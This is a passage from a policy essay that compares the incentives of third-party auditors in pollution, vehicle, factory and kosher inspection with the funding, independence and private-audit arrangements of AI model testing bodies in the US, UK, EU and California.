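Ontario had enough laboratories to test the water but lacked a reporting rule, which officials could fix with a regulation that took three months to introduce. In England, too few auditors were willing to do the work at the price offered. They already had to give a public opinion on each council's accounts. When the government added firm deadlines, auditors issued disclaimed opinions because there was still not enough skilled labour to complete the audits.

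The kind of work probably explains much of the difference. A test for bacteria follows a standard method and takes about a day, and the accredited laboratories had told Ontario's officials that they could quadruple their capacity very quickly. An audit takes far longer and depends on people with years of training. The English problem therefore seems more likely to recur where few people have the skills to do the checks, as with audits of AI models.

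The two problems can also occur together. Walkerton lost G.A.P., a laboratory that reported contamination voluntarily, because it could not do routine tests at its competitors' prices. A reporting rule would have protected the town from the consequences in May 2000, but it would not have kept G.A.P. in the market. A government that hands over checks to save money has to watch prices as well as rules, and if prices must rise to keep good providers, the government saves less.

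## What changes when the inspected firm pays the inspector

When a firm hires an auditor whose report goes to the regulator, the auditor may lose the firm's business the next year if it reports a violation, but the regulator may find out and punish it if it falsely reports that all is well. The laboratory that tested Walkerton's water did not face this choice, because no law required it to tell anyone but its client.

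### What the auditor stands to lose

Let *F* be the fees that the auditor expects from the client in future, *q* the chance that an honest bad report loses the client, *d* the chance that someone detects a false report, and *P* the penalty. An auditor that cares only about money will falsify the report if

q × F > d × P.

Suppose a client would pay an auditor £400,000 in future fees, the auditor has a 50 percent chance of losing them after an honest but unfavourable report, and the penalty for a false report is £2 million. Honesty then costs the auditor £200,000 on average. If 20 percent of false reports are detected, a false report costs £400,000 on average, so the auditor does better by telling the truth. If only 5 percent are detected, it costs £100,000 on average, and the auditor does better by lying. The average costs are equal at a detection rate of 10 percent.

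A regulator can detect private auditors' false reports with back-checks, which are repeat inspections. Suppose private auditors carry out 1,000 audits a year, and a back-check costs £10,000 and always exposes a false report.

| Audits repeated | Cost to the regulator | Expected penalty for a false report | Expected loss from an honest bad report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £0.5 million | £100,000 | £200,000 |
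| 10% | £1 million | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| 20% | £2 million | £400,000 | £200,000 |

At the same price per visit, the regulator would need £10 million to do all the audits itself. Private auditing can therefore save the public a lot of money even with back-checks, but the regulator must keep a budget of more than £1 million a year to make honesty more profitable than cheating. A government that handed the audits over because it did not want to fund the regulator may not leave it that much.

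Real back-checks are less reliable than this. Pollution varies from day to day, so a higher second reading does not prove that the first was false. If back-checks exposed only half of the false reports they tested, the regulator would have to repeat twice as many audits. It could raise the penalty instead, but a small audit firm that cannot pay a large fine may worry more about losing its licence. The formula also leaves out conscience, which keeps some auditors honest, and the money an auditor saves by inventing a reading instead of taking one.

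### False readings in Gujarat

The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes the experiment.

In 1996, Gujarat began requiring plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The state's High Court introduced the scheme because inspections seemed to have failed to enforce the pollution limits. The auditor visited each plant in three seasons, measured its pollution, and reported to both the plant and the regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row,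 and it could lose its certification for inaccurate reports.

In practice, nobody had much faith in the audits. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors presumably reported some readings they had not taken. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

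The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, while the others went on hiring their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
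- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

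Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, which showed how false the ordinary audits were. Auditors reported that 93 percent of these plants met the limit for particles from boiler chimneys. They put 73 percent just below it, at 75 to 100 percent of the permitted level. The back-checks found only 19 percent in that range and 59 percent over the limit. The auditors seem to have picked figures that would pass without attracting attention.

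Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limits. The new system cut this share by about 80 percent, to between 5 and 6 percent, but suspiciously many particle readings still fell just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen or paid it. So the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining the scheme. Most of the bias in Gujarat disappeared when the incentives changed, which is some evidence against a more pessimistic view that Duflo and colleagues cite from earlier research, that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

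Plants under the new system also polluted less in response. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The size of the estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

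The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain why. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in over 70 percent of cases. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in fewer than 10 percent. Honest reports therefore gave very dirty plants good reason to clean up but were little threat to plants slightly over the limit. If the regulator had been unable to punish anyone, it might have learned more about the pollution from better audits, but the pollution might not have fallen.

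### Which change made the auditors honest

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee and the back-checks, because every plant under the new system got all four changes. The researchers judged that they had too few plants to test each change on its own.

The evidence about the accuracy bonus is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but all the auditors became eligible at the same time, so something else may have changed as well. The evidence for back-checks is tentative. Near the end of the experiment, auditors with a recent back-check at one of their plants reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps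 because they now realized that a back-check was possible there too.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and keep inventing figures. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still be valuable even with some back-checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work. This last problem arose with council audits in England, where an outside body appointed most of the auditors but too few were willing to do the work at the price.

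The English case also qualifies the study's 2013 claim that the audited party hired the auditor directly in every market known to its researchers. England's Audit Commission was appointing auditors to councils at that time. Councils are not companies, but the example shows that a government can run such a system on a large scale for years.

The researchers tentatively estimate that their system cost an extra $1,300 or so per plant and brought about $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. They raised the money for the auditors' fees themselves, so the experiment does not show whether a legislature would keep paying. It also does not show what would happen after two years, when auditors and back-checkers might have learned to collude. About three in ten plants filed no audit in a typical year under either system, and making auditors more honest does not solve the problem of plants avoiding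 audits.

### Customers who shop for a pass

New York State's vehicle emissions tests show what can happen when a government fixes the auditor's fee but lets the customer choose the auditor. Private garages, car dealers and petrol stations do the tests. During the study period, the state set the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could attract customers by passing their cars but not by charging less.

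*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Car owners who failed a test were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the following year. The station stood to lose their service and repair business, which was worth much more than the test fee. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost over $2,200 a year, and gross margins on such work were typically 50 percent. So *F* in the formula should include everything the auditor hopes to sell to the client, not just audits.

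Stations with more rivals nearby passed a larger share of cars. Each additional station within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate about 0.07 percentage points higher. Because only 7 percent of cars failed, this amounts to about one extra pass for every 100 cars that should have failed. The first rival had roughly three times this effect, and pass rates kept rising until a station had five or six rivals.

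Bennett and colleagues did not catch stations cheating. They inferred it from pass rates, after allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the area. Drivers in busy areas might still look after their cars better in ways that these data miss. Two further comparisons make this explanation less likely:

- 442 stations tested only vehicles from their own organization's fleet, such as those of a city or a utility, and had no customers to lose. They did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
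- A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the data stored in the car's computer, and the rules made this trick easier with cars from before 2001. Competition raised the pass rates of these older cars but had almost no effect on newer ones.

New stations reacted much more strongly to nearby rivals than established stations did. Where they had no rivals, they were slightly stricter than other stations. New businesses have few loyal customers, and in New York they could not attract customers with a low introductory price.

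All this happened even though the state checked the stations. In 2010 it made nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. These checks may be one reason the effect of competition was small, but they did not eliminate it. A government that encourages more private auditors to enter a market, in the hope of lower prices or shorter queues, should expect to need more back-checks.

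### Paying for an audit and choosing the auditor

In most private audits the firm both pays the auditor and chooses it, so it is hard to tell which matters more. Audits of factories that supply international brands provide some evidence, because the brand often controls the choice of auditor even when the factory pays.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for breaches of the brands' rules on issues such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. They recorded 8 percent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the brand did, an average of 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. The researchers compared audits of the same factory over time, so lasting differences between factories do not explain the gap.

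In the factory audits, having the brand pay instead of the supplier raised the number of reported violations by only about a tenth. This effect looks small beside the one in Gujarat, where auditors who worked for the plants reported about 17 percent of readings as over the limit, while those under the new system reported about 32 percent. One plausible reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A supplier that paid may have had little power to replace the auditor, and the auditing company would have wanted to keep the brands' business too. If this is right, who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays. But the two studies measured different things in different industries, and the Gujarat system also included back-checks and a higher fee.

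The factory study has no back-checks, so nobody knows how many violations the auditors missed when the brand paid. A simple count also gives all violations equal weight, although some are far more dangerous than others. Short and colleagues mention a factory in Pakistan where a fire killed hundreds of workers in 2012, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met a standard that forbade such conditions.

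Some of the other differences between audits had nothing to do with money. Teams reported 4 percent fewer violations if one of their members had audited the factory before, perhaps because returning auditors look for the same problems each time or get on too well with the managers. Teams whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses reported, on average, about one more violation than those whose best-trained member had taken two. That difference is bigger than the one between audits paid for by the supplier and audits paid for by the brand, so a regulator that fixed only the conflict of interest could still end up with poor audits.

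### When reputation does the work of back-checks

Kosher certification tells buyers that a product meets Jewish dietary law. Although food companies pay for it, it seems to work well now. It worked less well around 1900, when the American kosher meat trade had a reputation for rigged prices, racketeering and sometimes murder, according to *Kosher* (Lytton, 2013). Independent agencies later reformed the trade with common standards, professional training and checks on their own staff. More than 300 private certifiers now operate.

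Lytton attributes the agencies' reliability to several features of the market. Enough buyers want certified food that companies will pay for real inspections. The agencies compete to be the most trustworthy, he writes in an article for the Cato Institute, and train their inspectors in food chemistry as well as religious law. An agency that certifies a finished product also relies on the agencies that certified its ingredients. Some buyers look for mistakes themselves, such as dairy ingredients in a product labeled as containing no milk (Food Safety News, 2013). These buyers warn one another about unreliable agencies through social networks and online.

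The auditor's calculation shows why these features help. Suppose an agency has 100 clients, each worth £400,000 in future fees, and a scandal would drive away a fifth of them, costing it £8 million. Even if buyers and rival agencies had only a 5 percent chance of detecting a false certificate, the expected loss would be £400,000, twice what the agency would lose on average by being honest with a client. An agency with only five clients would expect to lose £20,000, so it would profit from lying. Concentration may therefore make certifiers more careful, and The Forward's *In Kosher, We Trust?* reports that the five largest agencies control 80 percent of the market.

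Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a concentrated market have better incentives, but they add that recent American history suggests even very concentrated markets need public oversight to keep reports reliable. Before the financial crisis, a few large firms dominated credit rating, and they took payment from the companies whose securities they rated.

The more important condition is that kosher buyers want a strict certifier. A food company gains nothing from a lenient agency if its customers don't trust the label. In New York, the customer was the car owner, who wanted a pass rather than an accurate result. Competition therefore encouraged strict certification of kosher food but lenient inspection of cars.

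Critics object that private certifiers are less open and accountable than government agencies and give the public less say in their rules. Lytton replies in *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* that his two examples, kosher food and fire safety, compare favourably with government regulation on these points. He does not claim that all private certification works as well. In a 2013 talk, he described kosher certification as a model for reforming systems that had performed worse, such as private food safety audits (The Regulatory Review's *Could Kosher Certification Improve Food Safety and Nutritional Labeling?* (2013)). His evidence is mainly an account of institutions and incentives, whereas the evidence from Gujarat came from comparing certificates with repeat inspections.

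Legal liability can also help deter false certificates, particularly from product safety laboratories. If a laboratory wrongly approves an electric heater that starts a fire, the victims may be able to sue. Suppose a false certificate has a 3 percent chance of leading to an accident for which the laboratory must pay £10 million. The expected cost is £300,000, enough to make honesty more profitable in the earlier example even without back-checks. This works only if people can trace the harm to the product and the laboratory has the money or insurance to pay. An insurer that would have to cover the damages also has a reason to check the laboratory's work.

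These conditions are mostly absent for industrial pollution. Many plants may discharge into the same river, so people who fall ill downstream would struggle to prove which plant harmed them, let alone which auditor's false report allowed it. Most of them do not buy what the plant makes, and its customers may live far away and never hear of the audit. Neither reputation nor liability gives the auditor much reason to be honest, so the regulator has to provide one by doing back-checks, for which it needs its own money and staff.

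## The budgets of public AI testing bodies

Public bodies that test AI models are so new that they have had little capacity to lose, and it is often doubtful that they ever had enough. Three of the most prominent are the US Commerce Department's testing centre, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the European Union's AI Office. The American centre has little money, and UK AISI has several times as much. Neither has the power to make a company hand over a model. The AI Office can draw on strong legal powers but needs skilled staff to use them.

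### The American centre

The Biden administration founded the American centre as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards for American industry.

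CAISI tests whether AI models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, often before the public can use them. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need these versions because an ordinary model may refuse to help with an attack even if it is capable of helping.

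The developers provide this access voluntarily, so one that disliked a test could presumably stop cooperating. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which argues for a stronger centre, says that nobody at the AI companies or in the federal government is legally required to listen to CAISI.

Congress gave the AI testing centre CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The 2026 spending agreement, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, required NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for CAISI.

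The same agreement directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities and foreign models, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. Any of this work that was new to CAISI was in effect a budget cut.

CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The loan covers two years, so Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million. The loan can pay for computers or a short project, but it is poorly suited to hiring permanent staff because it will run out and the centre may have to repay it.

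### Britain's larger budget

Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much funding as CAISSI, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. The ratios differ because Transformer counts half of the loan in CAISSI's budget, which brings it to $15 million, and ABC News does not, which leaves it at $10 million. Both ratios imply that UK AISI has between $80 million and $90 million a year.

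The lower ratio is a better guide to what the two bodies could spend in 2026. The higher ratio is more useful for judging the long run, since it includes only the money that CAISSI can hope to receive every year. The gap is striking on either measure, given that most leading developers are American.

UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, and it seems to find more vulnerabilities. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none that CAISI did. But published findings are an imperfect measure of a testing body's work. CAISI's agreements allow tests in classified settings, and developers may not be free to publish the results.

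Like CAISI, UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers, and its influence comes largely from its place in government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to be the chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. A testing body can therefore be close to political leaders and still do useful work, which is relevant to the later dispute about CAISI and the White House.

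### Legal powers in the European Union

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from companies that develop general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models itself, and require access to them, including their source code. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

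The Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Private parties would then do some of the checking, but the developer would not choose them. In that respect, the arrangement would be more like the reformed pollution audits in Gujarat than the tests New York garages ran on their own customers' cars.

Someone at the AI Office would still have to decide which models to test, tell the experts what to look for, and notice if their work was poor. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, also had legal authority over Boeing, but perhaps had too few experienced engineers to use it well.

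### How many people the work needs

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, estimated how many staff a public body would need to audit advanced AI. They studied nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, mostly in the United States, and counted the public employees who worked on audits in several of them. They then scaled each count to the size of the American advanced AI industry, which they took to be $25 billion.

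The number of auditing staff a regulator needs seems to be roughly proportional to the size of the industry. If a regulator has 1,800 auditing staff for an industry worth $50 billion, the regulator of an industry half that size would need 900.

| What the public body oversees | Auditing staff | Staff scaled to a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
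| Aircraft | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Securities | 30 | Under 30 |
| Telecommunications devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues concluded that a body in a jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU would need hundreds of auditing staff if AI remained as risky as the industries at the top of the table and a few companies continued to dominate it. They assumed that a demanding test of a single threat could occupy up to a dozen auditors.

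The wide range shows how rough the method is. The nuclear estimate multiplies a team of 40 by a factor of 31 to 50, so a small error in the team's size or the size of the nuclear industry would change the result by hundreds of people. The estimate based on medical devices is less than a sixth of the nuclear one. Stein and colleagues call their figures "initial, rough approximations" and accept that the size of the AI industry does not necessarily determine how many audits it needs.

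They also did not measure how well the existing regimes work. This matters especially for the aviation estimate because their sample includes the FAA, and an AI testing body could match the FAA's staffing and still be too small.

The American AI industry has grown considerably since 2024, so the same method would now give higher numbers. If its revenue had only doubled, the estimate based on aviation would rise to between 1,200 and 1,800 people. But revenue can double because the same companies sell more access to the same models, which requires little extra testing. New developers, models and dangerous abilities probably add more testing work than higher sales do.

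The bottom of the table may be most relevant to a government that doesn't want to pay for hundreds of auditors. Public bodies need far fewer staff when private auditors do most of the checking and officials only supervise them. Stein and colleagues recommend this arrangement for audits of how a company is run and for routine tests that need no inside access to a model. They want public bodies to be directly involved in the tests most critical to safety, especially those that require sensitive information about how a model works. A government that funds only a few dozen people can supervise private auditors but will mostly be unable to do the difficult tests itself.

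### The administration's request for 2027

The Trump administration asked Congress to increase CAISI's budget by $16.053 million, to $27 million, in fiscal 2027, according to the House Science Committee's hearing briefing *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluations of American and foreign systems, and $5 million would pay for work that includes researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models. The request would also support 34 new posts for AI-related work.

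*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives slightly different totals, with CAISSI's total rising from $11 million to $28 million. The difference probably comes from $0.947 million of routine adjustments, which this total seems to include and the committee's does not.

The $16.053 million comes to about $472,000 for each of the 34 posts. Much of this presumably pays for computing and equipment as well as salaries. At the same rate, each amount under discussion would support roughly the following number of people.

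| Annual funding for CAISSI | Amount | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for 2026 | $10 million | 21 |
| Appropriation plus half of the loan | $15 million | 32 |
| Bill before the House (H.R. 9363) | $20 million | 42 |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $27 million | 57 |
| Estimate by the bill's sponsor | $100 million | 212 |

These are not counts of actual employees, and a centre that hired senior researchers at competitive salaries would get fewer people for the money. Only the largest amount would pay for close to the hundreds of staff Stein and colleagues had in mind. The administration's request would more than double the centre's budget but still leave it well short of that number.

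Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by mid-November 2026, although the fiscal year began on 1 October. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) sent its Commerce bill to the full House on 15 May. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its own version only on 12 November, and described the release as a step towards completing the year's appropriations.

The House committee's bill would give NIST about $1.3 billion, by Gates and Szakal's figures, and the Senate version would give it $1.1 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Even with the full $27 million, CAISSI would account for less than 3 percent of either total, so these totals don't show whether the centre's budget would double or stay flat. Until Congress agrees, agencies usually have to manage on temporary funding at about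 the previous year's level, which makes hiring difficult.

### A bill that stopped at $20 million

H.R. 9363, a bill by Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, would give CAISSI a basis in law and authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

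Obernolte himself called the amount "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. Transformer attributes the limit to a House rule that a bill cannot authorize more for an agency than the ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for CAISSI.

Both explanations may be true. A sponsor who cannot get more than $20 million past the rule has little reason to defend a precise estimate of $100 million. The committee's Republican chairman supported a higher amount but did not want it to endanger the bill, and its senior Democrat said she would have backed Obernolte's amendment.

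Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Such a cap could keep the centre small even if Congress later provided more money.

The bill would authorize the amount Congress may grant CAISSI, but the centre would get none of that money until Congress passed a separate appropriation. After the committee's vote, the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate, and it will lapse if they do not approve it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

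The bill's more durable benefit might be legal protection for CAISSI. The law does not currently set out the centre's responsibilities, so an administration can easily redirect or abolish it. The bill would make that harder. It also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST, partly because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with a testing body's duty to report that a profitable product is dangerous.

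### Orders from the White House

CAISSI lost much of its independence in 2026 while its annual appropriation stayed the same. In April, the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to that company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that the Commerce Department gave no reason for the resignation. Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director, and CAISSI still had no permanent leader in November.

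In June, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among them, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models and share its results within the government. The White House had also made it remove an announcement of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

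Some results can legitimately be kept secret, since a detailed report on how a model finds weaknesses in software could help criminals as well as defenders. But this is a better reason to withhold particular details than to stop publishing altogether. The silence also lasted beyond the first weeks of the new policy. Members of Congress asked about it in August, and CAISSI was still not publishing its research in November.

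Without published assessments, outsiders cannot tell whether CAISSI is doing more work than before or almost none, whether it tests well, or whether officials act on its findings. When an inspectorate is underfunded, its records at least show that it carried out fewer inspections.

In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to CNA, which cited the news site The Information. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. In November, two former officials said that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to ABC News.

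Both accounts of the new arrangement rely on unnamed officials, but they are consistent with each other and with the June order, which also moved decisions about the centre's work towards the White House.

### Neglect or intent

No one is known to have stated an aim to weaken CAISI, which would be the strongest evidence of deliberate underfunding. Most known statements express the opposite aim. Kratsios told the House science committee in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". He explained that AI experts can easily earn more at private companies, and that the government needs money to attract them even for temporary service.

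David Sacks, a venture capitalist and White House adviser, came closest to making a hostile statement when he warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models. He was talking about testing in general, whoever ran it, so it would be a stretch to read his warning as a plan for CAISI's budget.

The administration's budget requests also suggest that it is not deliberately underfunding CAISI. Its 2027 request would cut NIST's budget by 28 percent, from $1,183.9 million to $854 million, excluding projects that members of Congress had added. Funding for NIST's work on quantum technology would fall by $28 million and for biotechnology by $19 million, while CAISI's funding would more than double. If the administration had wanted to close the centre quietly, it could have included it in these cuts and called them austerity.

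The request is weak evidence of what the White House wanted later. An administration can easily ask for money, and Congress may ignore the request. The White House also asked in April for money to publish evaluations, then stopped their publication in June. But Kratsios repeated the case for more resources in July, so the administration had not simply lost interest in a larger centre.

In June, OpenAI called for CAISSI to have more resources and responsibilities, which is also hard to reconcile with a plan by developers to underfund their own tester. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent a letter asking the leaders of the House appropriations committee to increase funding for NIST and CAISSI. Several smaller companies, including the software firm Workday, signed the letter alongside advocacy groups.

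OpenAI's support probably reflects some self-interest. CAISSI's civilian scientists test models by agreement and cannot block a release, whereas security officials might be more willing to delay one. A developer could therefore prefer a well-funded CAISSI to testing by security officials. It would still have a motive to strengthen this particular testing body, which is the opposite of what the claim about underfunded regulators would predict.

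The flat budget therefore fits the lowest of the three grades of evidence, a shortage with ordinary causes. Congress repeated the same amount for three years, a House rule limited the bill, and House members put off deciding how much the centre needed. The shortage may be just as harmful even though it was unplanned. It shows that a public body can remain too small even when a Republican sponsor, leading Democrats, the president's science adviser and a major developer all say it should grow.

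The loss of independence is a different matter, because it resulted from deliberate decisions to remove the director and stop publication. Depending on what the White House wanted to achieve, these decisions might count as structural deregulation in Freeman and Jacobs's sense, even if CAISI's funding rose.

### A transfer within the government

The White House may want to control AI testing rather than abandon it. The reports that describe CAISSI's loss of independence also contain a good deal of evidence for this. Some officials complained that the June executive order gave a new group work that CAISSI was already doing. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. If so, Kratsios was already helping to run the centre when he asked for more money for it in July, which makes sense if the White House wanted a bigger centre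 under its own control.

The government has also shown that it will interfere with developers. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before allowing it. Transformer reports that CAISI had little influence on these decisions, which depended more on a struggle among senior officials and business leaders. Still, the restrictions on two leading companies strongly suggest that the government has not handed oversight to the industry.

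On this reading, the power to judge models is moving from one part of the government to another. The third step in the claim, that work passes to private providers, would then be false. Some people see advantages for CAISI, because staff who work closely with the president's advisers may gain prominence and perhaps more funding.

Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House will alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. The treatment of Anthropic suggests that officials might also be strict with companies they dislike and lenient with others. Independent scientists who published their results would make either kind of favouritism easier to detect. Moving CAISSI's senior staff into the White House makes favouritism harder to detect, even if every test is done well.

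White House officials can decide whether a model is safe to release, but they cannot test it themselves, and CAISSI's budget pays for only a few dozen people at most. If officials want to judge more models than those people can examine, they will have to rely on tests by the developers or by auditors the developers hire. In September, the president also asked developers to police themselves under a voluntary accord, and his administration has not explained how it will monitor their compliance.

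## Private auditors for AI developers

The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 leaves the checking of AI models to the companies and to auditors they hire. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company that trains or releases frontier models should have four layers of control:

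1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team confirms that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

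The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Private parties would then perform all four oversight functions. The companies would write the rules, their staff would collect the evidence, their staff and auditors would judge it, and their boards would enforce the result. Even the FAA, which let Boeing's employees judge most of the 737 MAX's design, kept the power to write the rules and punish violations.

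The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". According to the National Law Review, it assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance and sets no penalties. It does not name the auditors, specify what qualifications they need or require anyone to publish their findings. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and keep the report from the public. The board committee may still help, since directors who ignored a written warning could find it hard to defend themselves after an accident. The signatories also accepted that turning these measures into law might eventually make sense.

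### California's registered auditors

California has begun to regulate AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law. SB 813 creates a higher tier of auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private bodies that the state approves for having shown they can assess the risks of AI models.

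Nine days later, Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The state's Government Operations Agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 required. It must open the register by 1 December 2027, thirteen months earlier than AB 1405 required. The order does not change when the law requires auditors to register, so unregistered auditors can keep working until 2029.

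Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), developers do not need an audit to operate in California, but they have an incentive to get one. If somebody sues a developer over harm from its model, the fact that it was audited to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the phrase is unclear, but courts may count an audit in the developer's favour.

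Earlier versions of the bill gave private certificates much more weight. The spring 2025 version would have protected developers from civil claims over any model certified by an approved private body, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A later version replaced this immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. Immunity would have given developers a strong reason to choose a lenient certifier, and it would have blocked lawsuits that might have exposed bad certificates.

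AB 1405 deals fairly well with obvious conflicts of interest. A registered auditor may not evaluate its own work, unlike Massachusetts's cleanup consultants, who often do. It also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the developer during the previous 12 months. But the rule on moving from the auditor to the developer is weak. An auditor's employee may not negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit, but may accept one as soon as it ends. An earlier version of the bill, also in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have made them wait 12 months.

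The developer may pay an IVO at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This rule prevents a developer from offering a bonus for a good report, but the developer could still switch to another IVO after a bad one.

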